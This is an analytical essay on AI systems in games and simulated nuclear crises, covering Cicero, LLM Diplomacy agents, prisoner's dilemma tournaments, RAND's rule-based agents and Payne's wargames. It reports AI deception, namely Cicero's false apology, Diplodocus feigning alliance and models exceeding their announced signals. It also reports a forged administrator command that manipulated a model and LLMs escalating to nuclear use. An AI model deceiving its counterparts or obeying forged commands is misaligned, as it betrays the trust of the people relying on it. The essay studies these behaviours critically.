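In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the right kind of self-play is guaranteed, given enough computing power, to converge on a strategy that nobody can beat on average. Chicken isn't such a game, because both drivers lose in a crash. Suppose two regret-minimising programs play it, and in the first round A keeps going while B swerves. Neither would have done better by switching, since A would have lost a point by swerving and B would have lost 100 by keeping going. They will therefore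 repeat those moves forever. In another pair, B may be the one that keeps going. If that B then plays the first pair's A, they crash, because each learned a good response to its own training partner.

### Cicero

Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Seven players each run a great power and compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. An attack usually needs support from another unit, often another player's, so players need allies and have to decide which promises to believe.

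*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the full game with people. An earlier self-play program had reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans, because it had learned conventions that its human allies didn't share. The team therefore tied Cicero's training to records of how people play.

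Cicero's dialogue model began as a fairly small language model trained on internet text, which the team trained further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. Imitation alone would have produced plausible messages that served no plan, so the researchers labelled each message with an "intent", the orders that the sender and recipient would probably give if the conversation stopped there. During play, a separate planner chose the intent and the dialogue model wrote a message to match. Experts judged 93 per cent of these messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 per cent for a version given neither the intent nor the board.

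The planner had to predict what the other six players would do. A purely rational prediction would miss human habits, and a purely imitative one would miss opportunities that a good player would see. The planner combined them by setting the probability of an order a in proportion to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often humans would give that order after the same conversation, Q(a) is how much it would benefit the player, and λ sets how closely predictions stick to human behaviour. Suppose that humans in a certain position keep faith with an ally 80 per cent of the time and betray it 20 per cent of the time, and that betrayal is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of betrayal is 22 per cent. With λ at 0.1 it is 40 per cent, and with λ at 0.02 it is 97 per cent. Cicero then chose a good response to its predictions, with a weaker pull towards human habits in its own moves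 than in its picture of other people's.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against players who did not know it was a machine. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. This was an achievement, though the format probably helped. Negotiating turns lasted five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure made Cicero's mistakes look like ordinary human ones.

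The results are better evidence of planning than of diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later assessment, concludes that Cicero can win most of its games but has not mastered communication and persuasion. Cicero also judged its messages only by their effect on orders in the current turn, ignoring how they would affect relationships over the rest of the game. Other governments would soon stop believing a government that negotiated this way.

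Cicero's designers made it largely honest because lying would make other players trust it less. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the team, told Dharna and colleagues that it stopped writing to a player it was about to betray. Its filters discarded the honest messages as harmful to its plan, so it sent nothing. If it had only annoyed a player it was still working with, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Nobody programmed this excuse, which people usually believed the first time. It probably came from the human messages in its training data.

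Diplodocus, Meta's system for a version of the game without messages, could deceive with moves alone. In one game it took one of Zijlstra's home territories, then repeatedly supported his units with moves that had no tactical use, which seemed to signal that it wanted an alliance. When he relaxed his guard, it attacked. It also took risks that experienced players avoid, once abandoning all of England, its home country, and later winning it back. Zijlstra admits that copying its riskier openings might raise his average score, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

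Dharna and colleagues conclude that systems trained to maximise expected reward tend to use up the margin of safety that people keep. This depends partly on how outcomes are scored, since a system whose payoffs included a disaster at −100 would have a reason to keep a margin. In Diplomacy, though, the worst result is one lost game out of many, so a system that learned there how much risk to take would be a bad guide to a crisis that happens once.

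### Diplomacy with ordinary language models

Cicero was a specialised system, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game with no extra training. Each turn, the software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and records earlier agreements. In the main test, each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combined years survived, territory held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, and the smallest model in the published ranking scored 29.4.

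Even when shown the legal moves, the models gave invalid orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time. Duffy and colleagues used another language model to compare promises with later orders in eight games for each of four models, and counted 35 to 51 per cent of promises as broken. The models most often broke promises to support another player's units or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom. But support orders are also the ones that general-purpose models most often get wrong, and the count includes promises that a model failed to carry out, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes.

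In the persuasion test by Duffy and colleagues, a model playing Turkey, which everyone regarded as an enemy, had one round of negotiation to improve its standing with players run by another small model, Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A forged administrator's command ordering the reader to obey worked 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for lies. Tests of human negotiators would not have looked for this weakness, because no foreign minister would fall for such a command. The test used only one target model, so other models may be harder to fool.

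A model's skill at negotiating is still hard to separate from its ability to win. According to *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), much of the research concentrates on how games end and neglects the conversations. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) addresses part of the problem by first testing whether a model can play at all, with passive neighbours and no negotiation. Duffy and colleagues' results show why this is worth doing. Without negotiation, o3 beat the next-best model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points, but its lead was only 0.65 points when negotiation was allowed, which could easily be chance. They speculate that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their land.

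### Prisoner's dilemmas with language models

Other researchers use much simpler games, in which they can calculate the right answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate.

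In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments that produced 31,949 decisions by language models. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Each player faced every other player in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of those that scored badly. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

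In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the chance that the game ends after each round determines whether cooperation makes sense. If that chance is 10 per cent and the opponent cooperates until betrayed, then always defects, a player who always cooperates can expect about 30 points, while a player who always defects can expect about 14. If the chance is 75 per cent, the figures are 4 and 5.3, so defecting is better.

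Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the chance that the match would end, cooperating in 85 per cent of its moves at the 10 per cent setting and in 2 per cent at the 75 per cent setting, where it grew from 2 copies to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves at the 75 per cent setting and had died out by the third phase. In one explanation it mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end, but still argued that cooperating would build trust. In the final tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 per cent of the time just after the other player had exploited it, compared with 9 per cent for Gemini.

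Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as evidence of strategic reasoning and not just memory, since random endings and unfamiliar opponents make a memorised strategy less useful. Their argument is reasonable up to a point, but the models could have learned from game theory textbooks that a short future favours defection. The 32,000 decisions are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers ran each tournament only once, GPT-4o mini made just 194 decisions in the tournament that eliminated it, and all the models were small and their developers have since replaced them.

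*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) presents the dilemma as a security problem. In each period the players choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Four models each played 20 games against copies of themselves in four versions of the game. The baseline had two players who didn't know how long the game would last. The other versions added a third player, a known length of exactly ten periods, or public messages between the players. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war, with some figures calculated from the differences Chupilkin reports.

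| Model | Baseline | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

The changes go in the direction that theory predicts. The known end had the largest effect because it allows backward induction. Nobody can retaliate after period ten, so both players should attack then. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in period nine, so they should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several models wrote out this reasoning before attacking. In laboratory versions of the repeated dilemma with a known end, people often cooperate until the last few rounds, so a model that used backward induction to predict their choices would do badly.

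The baseline rates deserve less weight than the differences between columns. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them numerical values, and the instructions did not specify whether rewards added up across periods. If a model applied the ranking to the whole game, attacking at once was a reasonable choice, and 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in the first period.

A bigger problem is that these results may not apply to nuclear weapons. In Chupilkin's game, a prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome is to do nothing while the other side attacks, and mutual attack is slightly better. GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". If those two outcomes were swapped, the game would be Chicken, and the same cautious reasoning would lead to restraint. Chicken better represents the situation between two countries with secure second-strike forces. An AI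 that often chooses war in the prisoner's dilemma could therefore still be very cautious in a nuclear crisis, and an evaluator would have to test it on Chicken to find out.

### What carries over to a real crisis

AI successes in Go, poker and Diplomacy all relied on known payoffs. The rules of Go define a win, and every player wants one. In the Cuban missile crisis, however, Kennedy had to work out what Khrushchev wanted while Khrushchev's demands were changing. Assigning disaster a payoff of −100 makes the brinkmanship calculation possible, but that number is an assumption, since no document in Moscow or Washington contained it.

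Games, unlike crises, also have a closed list of moves. Duffy's software could print every legal order because the rules of Diplomacy fix them. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 combined a public promise not to invade Cuba with a private assurance about missiles in Turkey. A list of options running from protest to air strike would have left this deal out, so a system that had learned to choose from that list would not have found it, however well it chose. Language models have an advantage over AlphaGo here because they can at least propose a move that nobody listed.

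Self-play and regret minimisation both need a simulator that gives the true consequences of each move. In a board game, the game itself is the simulator. The poker program can calculate its regret because it can compute what each alternative bet would have earned against the same cards. Historians still disagree about what an air strike on Cuba would have led to, so nobody can calculate the regret for Kennedy's decision against one. A designer can write a simulated Soviet Union and train a system against it, but over millions of games the system will learn the simulation's quirks along with any real strategic principles.

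An AI system for nuclear strategy could also play those millions of games only in simulation. Cicero learned its model of human behaviour from a large archive of games between real people. There have been at most a few dozen crises between nuclear-armed states, under different leaders and with different weapons. Without a comparable archive, there is no good way to estimate τ, the human habits that kept Cicero's predictions realistic.

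Defenders of simple games reply that the games were never meant to reproduce a crisis. Chupilkin says that his experiments are for probing mechanisms and generating hypotheses, and do not show how states would behave. The brinkmanship calculation supports this defense. It contains no facts about any country, yet it shows that an error about resolve directly changes the risk a government accepts, whatever value the government assigns to disaster. Learning programs can find such structure on their own. Dharna and colleagues describe how small agents that took account of their opponents' learning rediscovered tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

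Simple games are also useful for finding failures. A model that keeps cooperating for the sake of later rounds that probably won't happen is making a mistake that could also matter in a crisis. Correct play shows only that a model can reason when someone else has supplied the players, moves and payoffs. To advise in a crisis, it would have to work those out itself, starting with how likely the other government is to back down.

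## Predicting and influencing a particular government

Whether another government will back down depends a lot on which government it is. Judging this takes theory of mind, the ability to reason about what another actor believes, wants and expects, including what it believes about oneself. In the game of Chicken, driver A's best move is to keep going if driver B will swerve. If A throws the steering wheel out of the window to show that it can't swerve, A needs theory of mind to judge whether B saw this and whether B suspects that A can still steer.

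Psychologists usually apply the idea to individuals. It is harder to apply to a state, because a government has leaders who disagree, agencies with their own procedures, and a history with the particular rival it faces. An analyst can therefore judge the leader correctly and still mispredict what the state will do.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis described how leaders misread each other in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). They fit new information to what they already believe, see the other side's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, and find it hard to imagine that their own defensive measures frighten anyone. Two governments that only want to be safe can therefore alarm each other into an arms race or a war, which Jervis called a spiral. But he didn't think every conflict was a spiral. Reassurance calms a frightened government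 but encourages one that wants to expand, so good advice depends on working out which kind the opponent is.

On 27 October 1962 an American U-2 got lost on a flight to the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Union. The next day Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy knew the flight was a mistake, but the danger came from what Soviet officers might believe about it.

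Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the same crisis, explains why a state may act in ways that no single person planned. The Soviet Union took great care to ship its missiles to Cuba in secret. Its crews then built the launch sites without camouflage, in the layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. This combination makes little sense as one leader's plan, but it makes more sense if one organisation handled the shipping and another built the sites using its usual procedures. Allison also treated decisions as bargains among officials with different jobs and interests, which may produce a result none of them wanted.

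Suppose a leader has firmly decided to avoid any shooting, but each of ten units in the area independently has a 5 per cent chance of opening fire anyway. The chance that all ten hold fire is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An analyst who knew the leader's decision and predicted no shooting would therefore be wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

### Opponents made of rules

In the 1980s RAND built wargames for the Pentagon in which computer programs could replace the human teams. A Red Agent played the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent played the United States. RAND demonstrated a primitive first version in January 1981. *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models* (Schwabe, 1985) describes each agent as a hierarchy of models, from the national leadership down to the commanders of individual theatres of war. These models consisted largely of rules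 that a person could read and a computer could run.

Nobody at RAND knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis, so the designers built several versions of each side, called "Ivans" and "Sams". *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how to build one. The analyst wrote a short essay on an Ivan's worldview, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist covering matters such as his willingness to use nuclear weapons. The analyst then drew rough decision trees for a few important situations, such as a Soviet leader choosing how to invade Western Europe. These trees helped the analyst draft general principles, which the analyst then turned into many rules.

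One such rule made a particular Ivan treat a NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. Without that rule, mobilisation would have had no significance in the program.

To make a decision, the program assessed the situation, adjusted its assumptions about the opponent and other countries, and projected what would happen next. It then set a limit on how far it would escalate and chose its objectives and a war plan. Before carrying out the plan, it could simulate the war using its own model of the opponent. That model could be wrong, so an Ivan might choose a plan that worked in its simulation but failed against the actual Sam. The rules could also depend on context, as RAND wanted a single Soviet model to follow military doctrine in some situations and behave very differently in others.

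Having several Ivans is useful because the best action against the most likely one may be a bad choice overall. Suppose that analysts give a 70 per cent chance to an Ivan who would give in to an ultimatum and a 30 per cent chance to one who would fight. An ultimatum is worth 10 with the first and −50 with the second, while a quiet offer is worth 4 with the first and 1 with the second. An adviser who considered only the more likely Ivan would recommend the ultimatum, but its expected value is −8, compared with 3.1 for the offer. The ultimatum is better only if the chance of the Ivan who would fight is below about 11 per cent.

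RAND's programs mostly did not make this kind of calculation. Glaser and Davis (1983), in *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, compared formal decision analysis with rules of thumb. They concluded that formal analysis might be invaluable for developing and checking the rules, even if little of it appeared in the finished agents. Davis, Stan and Bennett (1983), in *Automated War Gaming as a Technique for Exploring Strategic Command and Control*, hoped to begin to address the problems that interested Allison, including divided governments and confusion.

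Much of what the project's designers learned came from writing the rules. Davis and colleagues found that this forced people to state their assumptions. Two analysts who seemed to disagree about whether the Soviet Union would use nuclear weapons in some situation might discover that they really disagreed about how plausible the situation was. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, reports that this rigour could change people's basic views about escalation. He also found that a Soviet commander's strategy critically affected the results, whereas most combat simulations of the time buried it in a database.

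Davis thought that the agents had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential", but he was assessing his own project. Programs that imitate experts usually copy people with a proven record, such as skilled diagnosticians. Davis and colleagues admitted that nobody had such a record in superpower wars, because there had never been one. They tested the prototypes by talking through hypothetical crises with experienced officials and players, and called their favourable conclusions "unabashedly subjective". The Soviet Union collapsed five years later, and nobody had found out which Ivan resembled it most closely.

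### A language model as Russia

A language model needs far less preparation than an Ivan because its training data already includes a great deal about Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and an off-the-shelf OpenAI model, which Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

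The institute gave the model a long prompt, which the institute called a weighted behavioural model. The prompt set out Russia's strategic priorities and assigned weights to different parts of its government, with Putin's regime given the most. It also included a penalty for escalation, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. Some weights changed during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. Each turn, the model had to combine all this into one national decision, with a short rationale and a line on each institution's view.

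The players found this Russia coherent and difficult to deal with. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also ordered deniable underwater operations and staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression. These moves split the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared a public defeat. Wolfe reports that attachés and outside experts recognised real Russian habits in the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action.

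They also found many faults in the model. It never made a nuclear threat or tried a private approach from one head of state to another. One expert called it logical and measured, which the Kremlin isn't always. It invented a safety zone under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, and the Latvian attaché caught the error. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Its ministries worked together without delays, corruption or false reports from below, so it was close to the single rational actor that Allison had warned about.

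Several of these faults came from the prompt, which left out military intelligence and described institutions without describing Putin's personality. Small changes to the weights were also a poor way to make the model react to events. Suppose that a government scores a restrained move and a sharp one out of ten, with made-up numbers:

| Part of the government | Weight | Restrained move | Sharp move |
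|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Defence ministry | 0.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Foreign ministry | 0.3 | 8 | 2 |

The weighted total is 6.7 for restraint and 4.9 for the sharp move. Adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight makes the totals 7.1 and 5.8, and it would take four such additions to reverse the decision. But if the leader feels humiliated and scores restraint 3 and the sharp move 9, that change alone reverses it, and the sharp move wins by 6.9 to 4.7. Wolfe suggests adding large shifts of this kind to the model, along with a profile of the leader, a stated objective and a record of the options the model rejected. This would bring back much of what RAND was building into its agents in 1986.

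A language model may also skip this arithmetic. A RAND rule ran exactly as written, but a weight in a prompt is only an instruction, which the model may follow loosely.

The players' approval is weak evidence that the model predicted Russia well. The institute ran one game, and no human team played Russia in the same scenario for comparison. The judges could only say whether the behaviour looked Russian to them. American intelligence had not expected the missiles in Cuba, so experts in 1962 might well have marked down a simulated Khrushchev for sending them. The mistakes that the attachés caught are better evidence, because anyone can check a claim about a maritime convention against its text. Wolfe acknowledges that such behaviour is inherently difficult to validate.

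### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne had language models play both sides of each game and recorded what each expected the other to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. The two fictional countries resembled the superpowers of about 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads, 16 army divisions and a cautious young president. State Beta had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and an experienced premier whom the briefing described as unpredictable. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and fear of a surprise attack.

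Each turn had three phases:

- **Reflection:** the model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty, and how well each side understood itself and the other.
- **Forecast:** it predicted the opponent's next action and gave its reasons and confidence.
- **Decision:** it announced an intention, called a signal, and separately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time. The program showed each model its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and kept a fading record of any serious betrayals before that.

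The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. They saw only a description of each action, but the program also gave each one a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. All-out conventional war was 100, nuclear signalling 125 and a single strike with a tactical nuclear weapon 450. The side that chose the higher-valued action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values, and a large enough lead ended the game.

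Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

The results changed sharply when a scenario had a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Gemini won one of four open-ended games and three of eight with a deadline. These counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its 12 games, the chance of all six being in games with a deadline would have been only about 3 per cent.

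GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more clearly than its results. Its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in deadline games, and it reached 450 or above in every deadline game, compared with 17 per cent of the open-ended ones. In the mineral race, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that there would be no chance to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. But the deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios also differed in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

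### How far the models escalated

News reports differed on what these models had done, partly because two different counts both came to 95 per cent. In Payne's paper, both sides reached at least nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, and at least one side reached tactical nuclear use (450 or above) in 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) put nuclear threats in its headline and quoted Payne on tactical nuclear use further down, while Tom's Hardware put tactical use in its headline.

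The share of games with a nuclear attack may be somewhat lower than the share that reached 450 or above, because the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats against cities. Payne reports three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a tactical weapon. The figures for each model are also lower than the share of games at 450 or above, since either side could take a game to that level. They cover 14 appearances per model, including both sides of its game against a copy of itself.

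| Model | 125 or above | 450 or above | 850 or above | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games, and it did not choose full nuclear war in either. It chose 950, a final warning, in one game and 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in the other. The accident rule then raised both to 1,000, which is full nuclear war, but some of the paper's footnotes still describe this as GPT-5.2's choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a game about surprise attack.

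The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in October 1962, so a simulated leader who never makes one may be a poor guide to how either would have acted.

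### Signals and deception

Payne argues that the models tried to deceive each other. He counts a signal as honest if the model's action was within 50 points of it. The models' forecasts appear beside their signals below. A positive bias means that a model expected a milder opponent than it faced.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Fell short | Average forecast error | Forecast bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
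| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 85 points | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 97 points | +43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 149 points | −55 |

Claude's signals matched 84 per cent of its actions below 200, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced, as did 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne sees this as a cunning strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later. Some of Claude's private reasoning supports this interpretation, including a passage in which it planned to exploit its opponent's expectation of restraint. But sorting turns by the action taken exaggerates the pattern, because even if the gaps between signals and actions were random, high actions would be more likely than low ones to exceed their signals.

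It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. According to one appendix, the opponent saw a signal only on the next turn, alongside the action. If so, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead anyone about the move it described. Another appendix implies that the opponent could consider the signal before acting, which would make deception much more useful.

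The accident rule undermines one of Payne's main examples. In the game about regime survival, he describes GPT-5.2 building a reputation for threatening more than it carried out, then striking on turn 19 with a signal of 725 and an action of 1,000. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as it had announced, and an accident raised the action to 1,000.

Models also had to interpret each other's accidental escalations. None ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, although the prompt invited them to consider doing so, and the opponent usually treated it as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and ignoring their circumstances. It also resembles the misperceptions Jervis described.

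How bad a mistake this was depends on the opponent. Suppose that accidents happen on 10 per cent of nuclear-level turns, and that an opponent deliberately exceeds its signal on 10 per cent of the rest. When the opponent exceeds its signal, the chance that it was an accident is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53 per cent. If it deliberately exceeds its signal on 70 per cent of the rest instead, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Assuming the worst was therefore fairly reasonable against an opponent like Claude once the crisis had turned nuclear, but much less so against a model that usually did what it announced.

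### Describing an opponent and predicting it

Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 kept backing away from its nuclear threats, and GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip rungs of the escalation ladder when that was to its advantage. Payne calls these descriptions remarkably perceptive. They may show theory of mind, but the program had shown each model its opponent's recent signals and actions, so a model could describe that behavior accurately without understanding the reasons for it.

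Forecasts are a better test because the models made them before seeing the opponent's move. The paper's main text gives the average errors of 85, 97 and 149 points as results for the open-ended games, but an appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The appendix is probably right, since it lists about 650 forecasts, roughly two for each of the tournament's 329 turns.

An average error of 85 points is hard to judge without a comparison. On this ladder, a model that expected artillery exchanges and got all-out conventional war would be off by only 40 points, and Payne would count the forecast as exact. GPT-5.2's game against itself also lowered its average error. That game lasted 40 turns without either side going above 125, and it supplied about 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts. If those forecasts were off by 25 points on average, its average error in the other games was about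 126.

The obvious baseline for Claude's forecasts is a rule that always predicts the opponent will repeat its last move. If the forecasts were no more accurate than that rule, Claude's psychological reasoning added nothing to them. Payne doesn't report how accurate the rule would have been.

The most revealing mistakes came near deadlines, when models recognized a danger but still predicted restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was far ahead. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed reluctant to use nuclear weapons but that "desperation may override those constraints", then predicted a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities, which scores 850, and won.

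Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of the game about regime survival, when it predicted all-out conventional war and GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. The prediction missed GPT-5.2's choice by 625 points. An accident then escalated the strikes to full nuclear war, which made the error look 275 points larger.

In a game about surprise attack, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted another nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 did choose a threat, a final warning, which became an attack only because of the accident rule. Gemini was right about the kind of move but underestimated its severity, though Payne presents the prediction as a catastrophic failure.

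Even the clear failures do not prove that the models ignored the dangers they named, because each forecast had to be a single action. A model that gave a 60 per cent chance to a demonstration and a 40 per cent chance to a threat against cities should still predict the demonstration, and would be wrong four times in ten. To find out whether a model had taken the danger into account, an evaluator would need to ask it for the probability of each possible action and check whether it prepared for the worse one.

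Other evidence also suggests that these models did not act on what they wrote. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then jumped to 850 on the same turn. GPT-5.2 recognised that Claude treated restraint as weakness, but kept showing restraint and lost. It also attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor self-control, apparently without considering that this might be deliberate. Payne calls this projection, which means assuming that an opponent thinks the way you do.

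GPT-5.2's sharp change in behaviour under deadlines shows why an accurate description of a player may not be enough to predict what it will do. Its opponents correctly described its restraint in the early turns, but they did not work out what a deadline would mean to a player that was about to lose. That requires imagining the crisis from the other side as well as knowing the player's past behaviour.

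Predicting GPT-5.2 is also different from predicting a government. The models had no rival agencies and no officers who might misunderstand an order, and the only accidents were those the program imposed. Their apparent personalities also came partly from their instructions. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it talked about using its unpredictability. But the briefing told any model playing Beta that Beta's leader was unpredictable, and Claude made a similar remark when it played that role. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, which is good evidence that the briefing was not the only influence.

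Influence is harder to test than prediction, because the test requires knowing what the opponent would have done otherwise. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with nearly the same success rate. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded, but does not report how often opponents de-escalated without a threat. If that rate was 15 per cent, the threats worked fairly well, but if it was 40 per cent, they made things worse.

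The Arctic game was even less useful for learning how to influence Russia. Wolfe reports that the model sometimes seemed to increase the pressure whatever NATO did. An official who practised against it could learn how pressure feels, but not which allied moves would make a Russian government stop applying it.

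## Why language models escalate in some simulated crises and not in others

An adviser in a crisis has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against a possible gain and find a way out that both sides could accept, because a government that wants its opponent to stop usually has to stop too. Suppose a government is losing a conventional war and values defeat at −20. A limited nuclear strike has a 70 per cent chance of forcing a good truce, worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance of starting a general nuclear war. If the adviser values nuclear war at −60, the strike is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60, or −11, which is better than defeat. If the adviser values nuclear war at −1,000, the strike is worth −293, which is much worse than defeat. But an adviser who thought of a ceasefire along the present front line, worth −8 and acceptable to the enemy, would reject the strike in both cases.

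In simulated crises that call for these abilities, some language models have used nuclear weapons and others have reached a settlement. Some possible causes lie in the models and others in the games, and they have different implications for using a model as an adviser.

### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation wrote a private assessment and chose up to three actions from 27 options, ranging from disarmament and peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and could also send messages. Another model then summarised the consequences for the next day. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a "neutral" start with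 no attack.

Four of the models, but not GPT-4-Base, had been trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind that people prefer.

A nation's escalation score for the day was the sum of the points for its actions. De-escalation counted −2, ordinary business 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. A nation that postured twice and opened peace talks scored 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The table gives results from the neutral start, with violent and nuclear actions as a share of all actions.

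| Model | Average score | Violent | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 per cent (the paper gives it as 256). All the models also built up their nations' forces, although they could have chosen to disarm, which would have made those nations more stable and better liked.

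The score alone is a poor measure of danger because it rises with the number of actions a model takes. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions as Llama-2-Chat and scored twice as high, even though GPT-4 never attacked anyone and Llama-2-Chat made about six violent moves per run.

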